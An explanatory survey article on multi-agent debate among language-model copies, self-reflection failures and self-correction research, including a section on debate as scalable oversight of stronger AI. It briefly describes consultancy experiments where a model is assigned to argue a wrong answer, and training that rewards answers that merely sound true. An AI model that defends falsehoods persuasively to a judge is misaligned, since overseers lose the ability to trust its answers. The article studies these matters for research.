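# Multi-Agent Debate as a Remedy for Failed Self-Reflection in Language Models

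## What self-reflection and debate between model copies are

Multi-agent debate is a family of procedures in which several copies of a language model read and respond to each other's arguments before the group settles on a final answer. Interest in it grew in 2023, when researchers found that asking a model to check its own work, which takes less computation than debate, often failed to correct its mistakes. Researchers had proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 for a different purpose, to help people judge answers they could not have worked out alone.

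*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in May 2023) compares self-reflection with debate on the translation of a Chinese sentence, 吃掉敌人一个师, which reports the destruction of an enemy division. The verb literally means "eat up", and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, translated the sentence as "Eat up an enemy division." When asked to keep refining its translation until it was satisfied, the model kept "eat up". The researchers then had copies of the same model debate the translation. The first copy again gave the literal version. The second, instructed to disagree, answered that in a military context the verb can also mean "eliminate" or "annihilate", and proposed "Eliminate an enemy division." A third copy, acting as judge, found no clear winner yet. In the next round, the first copy objected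 that "eliminate" loses the sense of devouring, the second replied that military Chinese uses the verb for complete destruction, and the judge chose "eliminate".

This is a single example that the researchers picked, so it proves little about how often debate helps. All three copies were the same model, so the first had access to the same information about military usage as the second. Oddly, reviewing its own answer did not bring that information out.

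### What makes two copies differ

Mechanically, a language model is a function. Training fixes a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, after which the model takes in text (the *prompt*) and returns text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because its software feeds the earlier messages back in each time.

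An *instance* of a model, which many papers call an *agent*, is a series of calls to one set of weights, with its own instructions and its own record of earlier messages. A debate between three instances needs only one model and a program that keeps their three prompts separate and copies the right text from one into another.

Two instances with identical weights can still give different answers, for two reasons:

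- *They receive different text.* In the translation debate, one copy's prompt assigned it the affirmative side and asked for its viewpoints. The other's read, in part, "You are negative side. You disagree with the affirmative side's points." After the opening, each copy also receives the *debate history*, the transcript of everything said so far. Liang and colleagues write it H, and a debater D is then a function from the history to the next contribution: D(H) = h.
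- *Chance enters the output.* A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software has to pick one. Always taking the most probable token, known as *greedy decoding*, gives more or less the same text every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and one different word early on can send a whole line of reasoning elsewhere. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness there is, with zero meaning essentially none.

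Liang and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature zero, so the instructions and the transcript did the work of setting the debaters apart. The other well-known debate paper of that month took the opposite route. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave every copy the same opening prompt in most of their experiments and still got a range of answers, which leaves sampling as the source of the variety. (A debate can also mix models from different companies. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats that as a separate way of giving agents distinct viewpoints, and there the weights differ too.)

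### Methods that need only one model

Debate builds on several simpler techniques and competes with some of them.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Asked how many cars are in a car park if there are three and two more arrive, the model writes that there are three already, that two more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5, where it might otherwise have written just "5". Later researchers got a similar effect from the instruction "Let's think step by step". The written steps matter for debate because an opponent can attack them.

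*Self-reflection*, strictly speaking, means that a model criticises and revises its own answer with no new outside information. The cleanest example is the loop that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from three prompts, one for answering (p₁), one for criticism (p₂) and one for revision (p₃). With M for the model and x for the question, the first pass goes:

1. y₀ = M(p₁, x), a first answer;
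2. f₀ = M(p₂, x, y₀), the model's feedback on that answer;
3. y₁ = M(p₃, x, y₀, f₀), a revised answer.

The loop repeats, with all earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, until the feedback contains no more changes or the loop reaches a limit (four rounds in their tests). In one of their examples, the first answer is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the program is slow and could use the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision uses it. The same M does all three jobs, and apart from some worked examples in the prompts, it receives no outside information after x, so if M cannot detect that y₀ is wrong, no later step will supply the information it lacks.

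People often use "self-reflection" more loosely, to include systems that get outside feedback. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularise the term. Its system attempts a task, gets a score, writes itself a note on what went wrong, and tries again with the note in its prompt. But the score frequently comes from outside the model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the program compared each answer with the correct one and gave the system the result. Deciding whether to try again is much easier with that information than without it. Liang and colleagues cite *Reflexion* for the self-reflection method they compare with debate, but in their version the model decides for itself when its translation is good enough. Results obtained with outside feedback therefore don't show how well their version should work.

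Van Duijn and colleagues call the term reflection "somewhat anthropomorphic" and leave open whether it describes the model or the ordinary program that calls the model in different roles.

*Self-consistency* involves no criticism. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked one model the same question many times (40 in their main experiments), let sampling vary the reasoning, and took the most common final answer. The idea is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different wrong answers. The samples are generated independently, whereas in debate each copy reads what the others wrote. This makes self-consistency an obvious control, because if debate beats it, the exchange of arguments has presumably helped. The method needs answers that a program can match against each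 other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good translations rarely agree word for word, so for translation Liang and colleagues replaced the vote with a separate scoring tool that picked the best of four samples.

Finally, a model can serve as a *judge* of text that it or another model produced, a practice usually called *LLM-as-a-judge* (LLM stands for "large language model"). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this practice against human preferences and found that strong models matched them over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched each other. A debate judge usually has to pick out what is true, which is harder than matching what people prefer. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, the judge also manages the debate. It either ends the exchange with a decision or, at the round limit, extracts an answer from the transcript.

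### From 2018 to 2023

The idea of having AI systems debate each other came from work on AI safety. A common way to train a model is to have people rate its outputs and reward the ones they like, but this works only to the extent that people can tell good outputs from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, asked what to do when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for people to spot. They suggested having a second, equally capable system point it out. Since the second system may be wrong or lying too, the first gets to reply, and so on.

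Irving and colleagues set debate up as a game. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides who won, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to consider the one line of argument that two strong opponents thought worth pursuing, rather than every fact about both places. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

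They also offered an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify one agent's solution to any problem in the class NP. If two agents play perfectly against each other, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is far larger. Perfect play is a strong assumption, and Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. Language models good enough to hold such a debate did not exist in 2018, and in the paper's one experiment, agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier.

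By 2023 models could argue in prose. *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* both appeared in March of that year, and the two debate papers followed in May. Liang and colleagues addressed a failure of self-reflection they called *degeneration of thought*, in which a model that has become confident in an answer, even a wrong one, fails to produce new ideas by reflecting. As a cure, they proposed the arrangement from the translation example, in which one debater answers, a second is told to disagree, and a judge decides. This form can be called *affirmative–negative debate*, though later papers often call it "Multi-Persona".

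In *peer debate*, the form Du and colleagues use, several equal copies of a model (three in most of their tests) answer the question separately, with no assigned sides and no judge. The program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response, repeating this for a set number of rounds. In one of their problems, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the copies must find the total. In the first round, one copy mishandles an unknown x and answers 225, while another finds 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595. After reading this, the first copy accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round it agrees on the correct total, 595. Du and colleagues found that their copies nearly always converged like this, though sometimes on a wrong answer. If copies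 still disagree at the end, later versions of the method usually take a vote.

### Two purposes

The 2018 game and the 2023 procedures have different aims, though their results are easy to confuse because both are called debate and both involve taking turns. Du and colleagues and Liang and colleagues wanted a better answer than one copy of the model would give. Irving and colleagues wanted a weaker judge to be able to assess stronger systems, a problem now known as *scalable oversight*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this distinction explicitly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They classify the 2023 papers as attempts to improve answers and their own work, which concentrates on judges weaker than the debaters, as scalable oversight.

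In the holiday game, the agent that opened with Alaska loses if it switches to Hawaii, whereas peer debate is meant to get agents to give up bad answers. The 2023 procedures run a debate every time someone wants an answer, but Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training. Once the agents have learned to give answers that would survive a debate, a user can take the opening answer without running one.

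Evidence that debate helps with oversight doesn't show that it improves the debaters' own answers, and the reverse is also true. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters who can read a science-fiction story argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that a program has checked against the text. Debate can help this judge a great deal without producing an answer the debaters couldn't already reach, and a judge model that reads the story does better without debate than this judge does with it. A good result here is therefore evidence about oversight, but almost none about whether debate would improve the debaters' own answers. Conversely, three copies may catch each other's arithmetic slips and score higher as a group, but this would not show that a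 weaker reader could tell which of two strong debaters was right. Failures don't transfer either. Even if debate turns out no better than voting on mathematics problems, a supervisor who distrusts the model would get little reassurance from a vote among its own samples and might still learn something from hearing it challenged.

When debate is meant to improve answers, the natural baseline is the same model working without debate, for instance by self-consistency. Oversight experiments test what the opponent adds, so they usually compare debate with a single unopposed adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline as *consultancy*. The judge sees two possible answers and talks to one expert, the consultant, who is assigned to argue for one of them. A coin flip decides which, so the consultant defends the wrong answer half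 the time, and the judge knows the odds. Michael and colleagues let the consultant write twice as much per round as each debater, so that the judge reads about the same amount in both settings.

Michael and colleagues intended forcing an adviser to lie half the time as a worst case of the training from human ratings that most chatbots go through. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards whatever *sounds* true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use is similar, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is questioning a consultant. In everyday use, though, the answer is usually more likely to be true than false.

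For that reason, consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own results. They added two other baselines. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. In the other, the judge answers without an adviser. If debate doesn't make the judge more accurate than this, it hasn't helped with oversight, even if it beats consultancy.

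## Why a model reviewing its own answer tends to keep it

Liang and colleagues define degeneration of thought as a failure in which a model that is confident in its answer "is unable to generate novel thoughts later through self-reflection", even if the answer is wrong. One of their examples is a geometry puzzle that asks how many times circle A turns as it rolls, without slipping, around the outside of circle B and back to its starting point. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B. The model divided one circumference by the other and got 3, but the right answer is 4, because the trip around B adds a turn. Asked to reflect, the model wrote that it understood the problem, had used the correct formula for the circumference, had calculated correctly, and was therefore confident in 3. The formula was correct, but the model was wrong to treat the puzzle as plain division, and it did not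 re-examine that choice when it reviewed its answer.

To see how general this is, Liang and colleagues made models go through five rounds of either self-reflection or debate before an answer counted as final. They compared each round with the one before it and marked the pair by hand, 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement. They then averaged the marks over many runs to get a disagreement rate for each round. In debate, this rate measures how often the two debaters oppose each other, and in self-reflection, how often the model contradicts itself. The rate for self-reflection was low, which they took as a sign that the model was sticking to the wrong answers from its chain of thought.

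This test measures whether a model changes its answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. A model that switched between two wrong answers would get the highest possible score, while one that kept a correct answer for five rounds would get zero. The comparison with debate is also uneven because one of the debaters is instructed to disagree. The definition starts from confidence, but the test doesn't measure it.

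Self-reflection also helped a little in their other experiments. For sentences with an ambiguous word, like the one about the enemy division, professional translators rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's first translations 3.14 out of 5 on average and its self-reflected ones 3.43. On 200 arithmetic questions with an intuitive wrong answer, reflection raised accuracy from 26.0% to 27.5%, a gain of three questions. So "unable" is too strong, though only slightly for the arithmetic questions.

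Liang and colleagues suggest three causes. Training may have given the model biases that distort its view of its own work, the model may resist change, and reflection brings in no outside feedback. They borrowed this list from writing about people, citing two works on whether reflection leads to wise choices and how human experts reflect. Saying that a language model resists change is closer to restating the result than explaining it.

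Liang and colleagues report figures for the first two causes, bias and rigidity, but these don't isolate either one. They measured bias by the rate at which human evaluators found ambiguity errors in translations, which was 29.0 for self-reflection and 24.8 for debate. They measured rigidity by diversity, defined as 100 minus a score for the word overlap between two translations, and got 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate. The self-reflection figure compares the model's first translation with its revised one, while the debate figure compares the affirmative side's translation with the negative side's, so an instruction to disagree raises the score whether or not it improves quality. To separate the causes, an experiment would have to remove one and leave the others in place. Liang and colleagues treat the third cause, missing feedback, as solved by the design of debate, since each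 debater hears from the other.

### Self-correction with and without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured correctness directly. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer and report problems, and then asked the question again with the review in the prompt. The model went through this loop at most twice. The questions came from three sets: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and 100 questions from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 answered all of them, while the stronger GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each of the two larger sets.

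They ran the loop in two ways. In one, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, as Shinn and colleagues had done. In the other, the model had to work out for itself whether to keep its answer. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model and question set | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | No answer key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
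| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Using the key inflates results because only wrong answers are revised, so accuracy cannot fall. On multiple-choice questions, this can produce a large gain without any reflection. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so replacing each wrong answer with a random pick from the other four, and then from the remaining three if that pick is also wrong, would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by reviewing its answers.

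On the GSM8K mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it did change, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options tend to look relevant and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. Meta's Llama 2 did even worse, with its accuracy on the mathematics problems falling from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds of review. Degeneration of thought describes only the cases where a wrong answer survives. Huang and colleagues attribute both these cases and the loss of correct answers to one weakness, that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

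The review prompts don't seem to have been at fault. The researchers tried three wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, and none beat its first-answer score of 91.5% on GSM8K. The mildest, which just asked the model to verify the answer and explain, came closest at 91.0%.

They also found a flaw in an earlier success. Madaan and colleagues had reported a jump from 44.0 to 67.0 on a constrained writing task, but their feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left vague. With the requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 straight away, and self-correction then pulled it down to 75.1. (The paper tested peer debate too, and found that it did worse than a vote among the same number of responses.)

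### Reflection inside a chain of thought

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to check their work without being asked. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers typically train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer is correct. Its chains of thought are full of phrases like "wait" and "let me check", which suggest, but don't establish, that checking makes the model good.

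Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often the checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. They called a reflection *confirmatory* if a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same, and *corrective* if the answer went from wrong to right.

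Over 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the purpose of reflection is to catch mistakes.

The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because these models are usually right, and a good checker should confirm right answers. A better measure is how often a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one at the next attempt. Kang and colleagues report a low rate, between 3.6% and 5.9%, for two smaller models that they trained themselves. Their method also misses corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model fixes a sign error halfway through a derivation, for example, the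 correction is counted as part of the first attempt.

Late reflection still has some value. When the researchers cut off one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a detector found a candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard American school math competition, it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of that loss may come from the detector firing too early, but a 5.8-point drop on hard problems is still larger than one would expect from the 2% figure.

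Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked at what the checks contain. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ often reach an answer and then add a verification phase unprompted. For DeepSeek-R1, this phase corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing their formatting. For QwQ, it corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little.

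The same researchers sorted 277,534 reasoning steps, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, into seventeen kinds. Steps checking for an error were common, but steps diagnosing its cause were rare. In one of the rare successes, the model noticed that a triangle had an area of 81 although part of it was supposed to have an area of 288. It worked out that it had taken coordinates from code meant only for drawing the figure, and started again without them. More often the model restarted without a diagnosis, and so had no reason to avoid the same mistake. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed less well with human experts on these rare kinds of step. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively, so self-monitoring may be improving.

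### Reflection prompted after an answer

A separate prompt asking for a review is closer to what Liang and colleagues studied, and reasoning models can be given one too. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether a revised answer avoids the type of error that made the revision necessary. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of short trick questions. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question the models wrote needed an obvious but wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing question from the test.

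Three of the eight models also judged the results. When a question failed, the model that had written it explained the failure, wrote itself some advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first. Because a few faults accounted for most failures, chance would have produced a repeat rate of about 74.7%. A model that had just described a fault was therefore nearly eleven percentage points more likely to repeat it than the general mix of faults would predict.

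OpenAI's o4-mini offered the riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test. The riddle is one of the test's best-known questions. On the second attempt, the model offered it again with the same justification.

Much of the overall gain probably came from trying again. A bare request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and only advice in the form of an explanation worked somewhat better. The reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others. One weakness of the study is that the judges agreed only moderately with human graders (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). More importantly for comparison with the earlier work, the models were told that their questions had failed, which made the task easier than self-reflection proper, where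 a model has to find that out itself.

The most encouraging result for prompted reflection comes from Chen and colleagues, who took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut off the chain of thought just after that answer. They then prompted the model, with examples, to ask what had caused the error, what would have happened under a different choice and how to change its approach. This fixed 43 of the 62, which suggests that the models often had what they needed to correct the answer but that a generic check didn't bring it out. However, the experiment has the same answer-key problem as the 2023 work. The researchers already knew that every answer was wrong, so they couldn't see whether the prompt would also make models change right answers. They also didn't compare the prompt with a plain second attempt.

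### Whether it matters whose mistake it is

Debate between copies of one model adds no knowledge that the model lacks. If debate helps, one reason could be that a copy finds mistakes more easily in text it receives from another source. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on this, but they disagree.

The strongest evidence in favour is from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's own reply already begins by stating that the answer is 3. In the other, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the first version a typical model stopped there and left the error alone, whereas in the second it objected that the answer is 2. Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

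blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 20% of the time after the same error in its own turn, has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across fourteen open models without reasoning training, on tasks from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or none, and some had slightly negative scores.

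This seems to support debate directly, since debate moves one copy's text into another copy's prompt, and Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly cure the blind spot for that reason. But the model is in the middle of a reply in the first version and starts a fresh one in the second, so the effect may depend more on the model's place in the conversation than on who wrote the text. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two. Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error also removed 89.3% of the blind spot without a second copy. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost level with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

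The bigger limitation is that the models hadn't made these mistakes themselves. Tsui therefore also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have known enough to catch more, but these rates are far below 64.5%.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing its own earlier choice affects a model's final one. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice attributed to a fictitious second model of stated accuracy, and then asked for a final choice. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when that answer was replaced with "xx". Some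 of the second figure is random variation from sampling. But when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

The models in this study also gave more weight to advice that contradicted them than Bayes' rule prescribes. An opponent can therefore get a model to change an answer it would have kept after reflection, but this may happen even when the opponent is wrong.

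Merely telling a model who wrote an answer has much less effect. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) gave models identical answers, labeled as either their own or another assistant's. The models rated answers labeled as their own about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the label made no detectable difference when they had to correct wrong answers. In one comparison, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test was too easy to show an effect. On a different set of questions, where the models did make mistakes, final accuracy differed by only 0.11 percentage points between the labels, well within the margin of error. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with computer code, including in reasoning models. Models judged the code's correctness less accurately when it appeared in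 their own earlier turn, but telling them they had written it had little effect.

So an error's position in the conversation matters, at least for some models, and the name attached to it hardly does. The error's plausibility may matter most. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model had to verify wrong answers it had not produced. It switched to a different answer in 99% of cases when the wrong answer was unrelated to the question, in 93% when it was easy to rule out, and in 75% when it was hard to rule out. A model's own mistakes are usually the wrong answers that looked most plausible to it, and they will probably look plausible to another copy with the same weights for the same reasons.

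*Verification Mirage* (2026) also supports this. Six models checked answers to questions about medical images, and each accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after the analysis adjusted for each checker's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were in general. One possible reason is that a model has the same blind spots when checking as when answering. A debate between copies changes where an error appears, but only a different model, or a prompt that draws out different knowledge, is likely to change how plausible it looks. In the translation example from the first section, a prompt to disagree was enough because the model already knew the military meaning.

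### Whether training improves self-correction

If the blind spot comes from training, more training might remove it. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. The typical example contained none in the ordinary collections, but between 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. People who write or rate sample answers prefer polished ones, so an assistant trained on those answers gets few examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it.

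Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76%. On planted errors in school mathematics problems, the blind spot fell from 97.1% to 34.7%, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. The model apparently learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new facts about arithmetic.

Kang and colleagues got a much less hopeful result for models' own mistakes. They trained two small models on chains of thought cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on six candidates instead of one improved results by about 4 points, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suspect that the repeated checks showed the models several ways to solve the same problem.

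They also varied the share of training examples that contained a successful correction, from none to all, but the models didn't get better at replacing a wrong candidate answer with a right one. Likewise, in the two pairs of models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, the training added 7.7 and 4.6 points to first-answer accuracy but only 0.1 and 0.3 points to what later reflection contributed.

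The two sets of results can both be right. A planted error is often one the model would not have made, so a habit of rechecking is enough to expose it. When a model has reached a wrong answer through its own reasoning, it tends to repeat that reasoning when it rechecks. Debaters mostly face errors of the second kind, made by themselves or by a copy, so Kang and colleagues' measure is the better guide to what training is likely to do for them.

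## How opposing roles are assigned and what they change

To stop a model from keeping its own answer, Liang and colleagues use the prompts and the order of speaking to make a second copy of the model reject that answer.

### Prompts and speaking order

Liang and colleagues give all the debaters the same opening prompt. In it, they welcome the debaters to a debate competition, tell them they needn't fully agree because the aim is to find the correct answer, and state the topic. The topic is how to put the sentence into English for translation tasks, and the problem itself for arithmetic.

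Each debater then gets the short role prompt described in the first section. The negative side's prompt ends with "Provide your reasons and answer." The request for an answer matters because an objection alone would leave the judge without an alternative to the affirmative side's answer.

The debaters speak one at a time in a fixed order, and each speech is a function of the debate history, Dᵢ(H) = h. With D₁ as the affirmative side, D₂ as the negative side and x as the topic, the first two rounds go:

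1. h₁ = D₁(x), an answer to the question;
2. h₂ = D₂(x, h₁), an objection and a rival answer;
3. the judge reads the history and either ends the debate or lets it continue;
4. h₃ = D₁(x, h₁, h₂), a reply to the objection;
5. h₄ = D₂(x, h₁, h₂, h₃), a reply to the reply.

The affirmative side has nothing to react to when it opens, so h₁ should be close to what the model would have answered alone. The negative side reads h₁ before answering, so its answer isn't an independent second opinion. It also always speaks last before the judge decides.

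Speaking last can be an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and political questions in pairs, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, by more than chance would explain. The questions had no agreed answers, so the result can't show whether this bias makes a judge less accurate. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, the same bias would favour the side whose job is to correct the opening answer, which is useful only if that answer is usually wrong.

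### The rolling circle, worked through

In the circle puzzle from the previous section, circle A has radius r and circle B has radius 3r. The model got 3 by dividing B's circumference by A's, 6πr ÷ 2πr, which would be correct if A rolled along a straight line of length 6πr.

But A's centre travels further than that when A rolls around the outside of B. It stays r + 3r = 4r from B's centre, so it covers 2π × 4r = 8πr in one trip. A circle that rolls without slipping turns once for every circumference its centre travels, so A turns 8πr ÷ 2πr = 4 times. The extra turn comes from going around B. A would turn once even if it slid around B with the same point always touching.

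In the debate, the affirmative side defended 3. The negative side objected that the trip around B counts too, and added one turn for it to A's three turns about its own centre to get 4. That total is correct, although A actually makes all four turns about its own centre. The judge chose 4, but its reasoning was muddled, because it faulted the affirmative side for considering only the rotation around B, the one turn that side had left out.

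In a second example, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s, and the debaters have to find her average speed. The affirmative side took the mean of the two speeds, 2 m/s. The negative side disagreed, but at first it only objected that the problem doesn't give the distance. After the debaters had established that the distance d is the same both ways, the negative side divided 2d by the total time, d + d/3, and got 1.5 m/s. The instruction to disagree stopped the model from settling on 2 m/s, but the right method came up only in the discussion that followed.

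### How much disagreement, and how many debaters

Liang and colleagues varied the strength of the disagreement by changing one passage of the opening prompt. They tested four versions on the 200 sentences with an ambiguous word:

| Level | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full consensus on every point |
| 1 | Disagreement on most things, with a little consensus on minor points |
| 2 (default) | No need to agree fully, since the aim is the correct answer |
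| 3 | Disagreement on every point and no consensus at all |

Moderate disagreement gave better translations than either full consensus or disagreement on every point. The debaters followed the level 3 prompt almost perfectly, with a disagreement rate of 0.988. Liang and colleagues speculate that at this level the debate becomes polarised and turns into a contest, though they didn't test this.

Oddly, the wording of level 1 demands more disagreement than that of level 2. If the negative side kept its usual role prompt, as it seems to have done, at level 0 it was told both to disagree and to agree about everything. The experiment is decent evidence against the two extremes, but it does little to show which level in between is best.

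Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) later tested a finer scale of roles in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy, and tried every combination in debates between two agents without a judge. Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best pairs often mixed the two types. But when both debaters were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranged only from 81.98% to 83.87% over 45 combinations. On a test of that size, each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so much of the range could be noise. The same model scored higher, at 85.50%, when it answered alone.

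Adding debaters didn't improve translations for Liang and colleagues either. With two, three and four debaters, translations scored 84.4, 83.1 and 82.9 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and human ratings fell from 3.69 to 3.58 and then 3.49 out of 5. They read about a tenth of the debates and found that the transcripts were longer and more complicated with more debaters. Debaters lost track of what others had argued, and the judge had more trouble extracting an answer. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were poor at handling long texts.

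If that is the reason, the penalty should shrink with newer models, and some evidence suggests it has. Yao and colleagues also tested debates with a judge, though without assigned sides. Going from two copies of Qwen3-32B to three made little difference. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fell from 86.7% to 86.1% on CommonsenseQA.

### When an opponent is worth having

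An opponent that always disagrees will challenge right answers as well as wrong ones. The accounting below comes from none of the papers, but it makes the trade-off plain. Suppose that the opening answer is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the debate corrects it with probability q. If it is right, the debate overturns it with probability h (for "harm", and no longer a speech). Accuracy after the debate is then

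p(1 − h) + (1 − p)q,

which is higher than p only if

(1 − p)q > ph.

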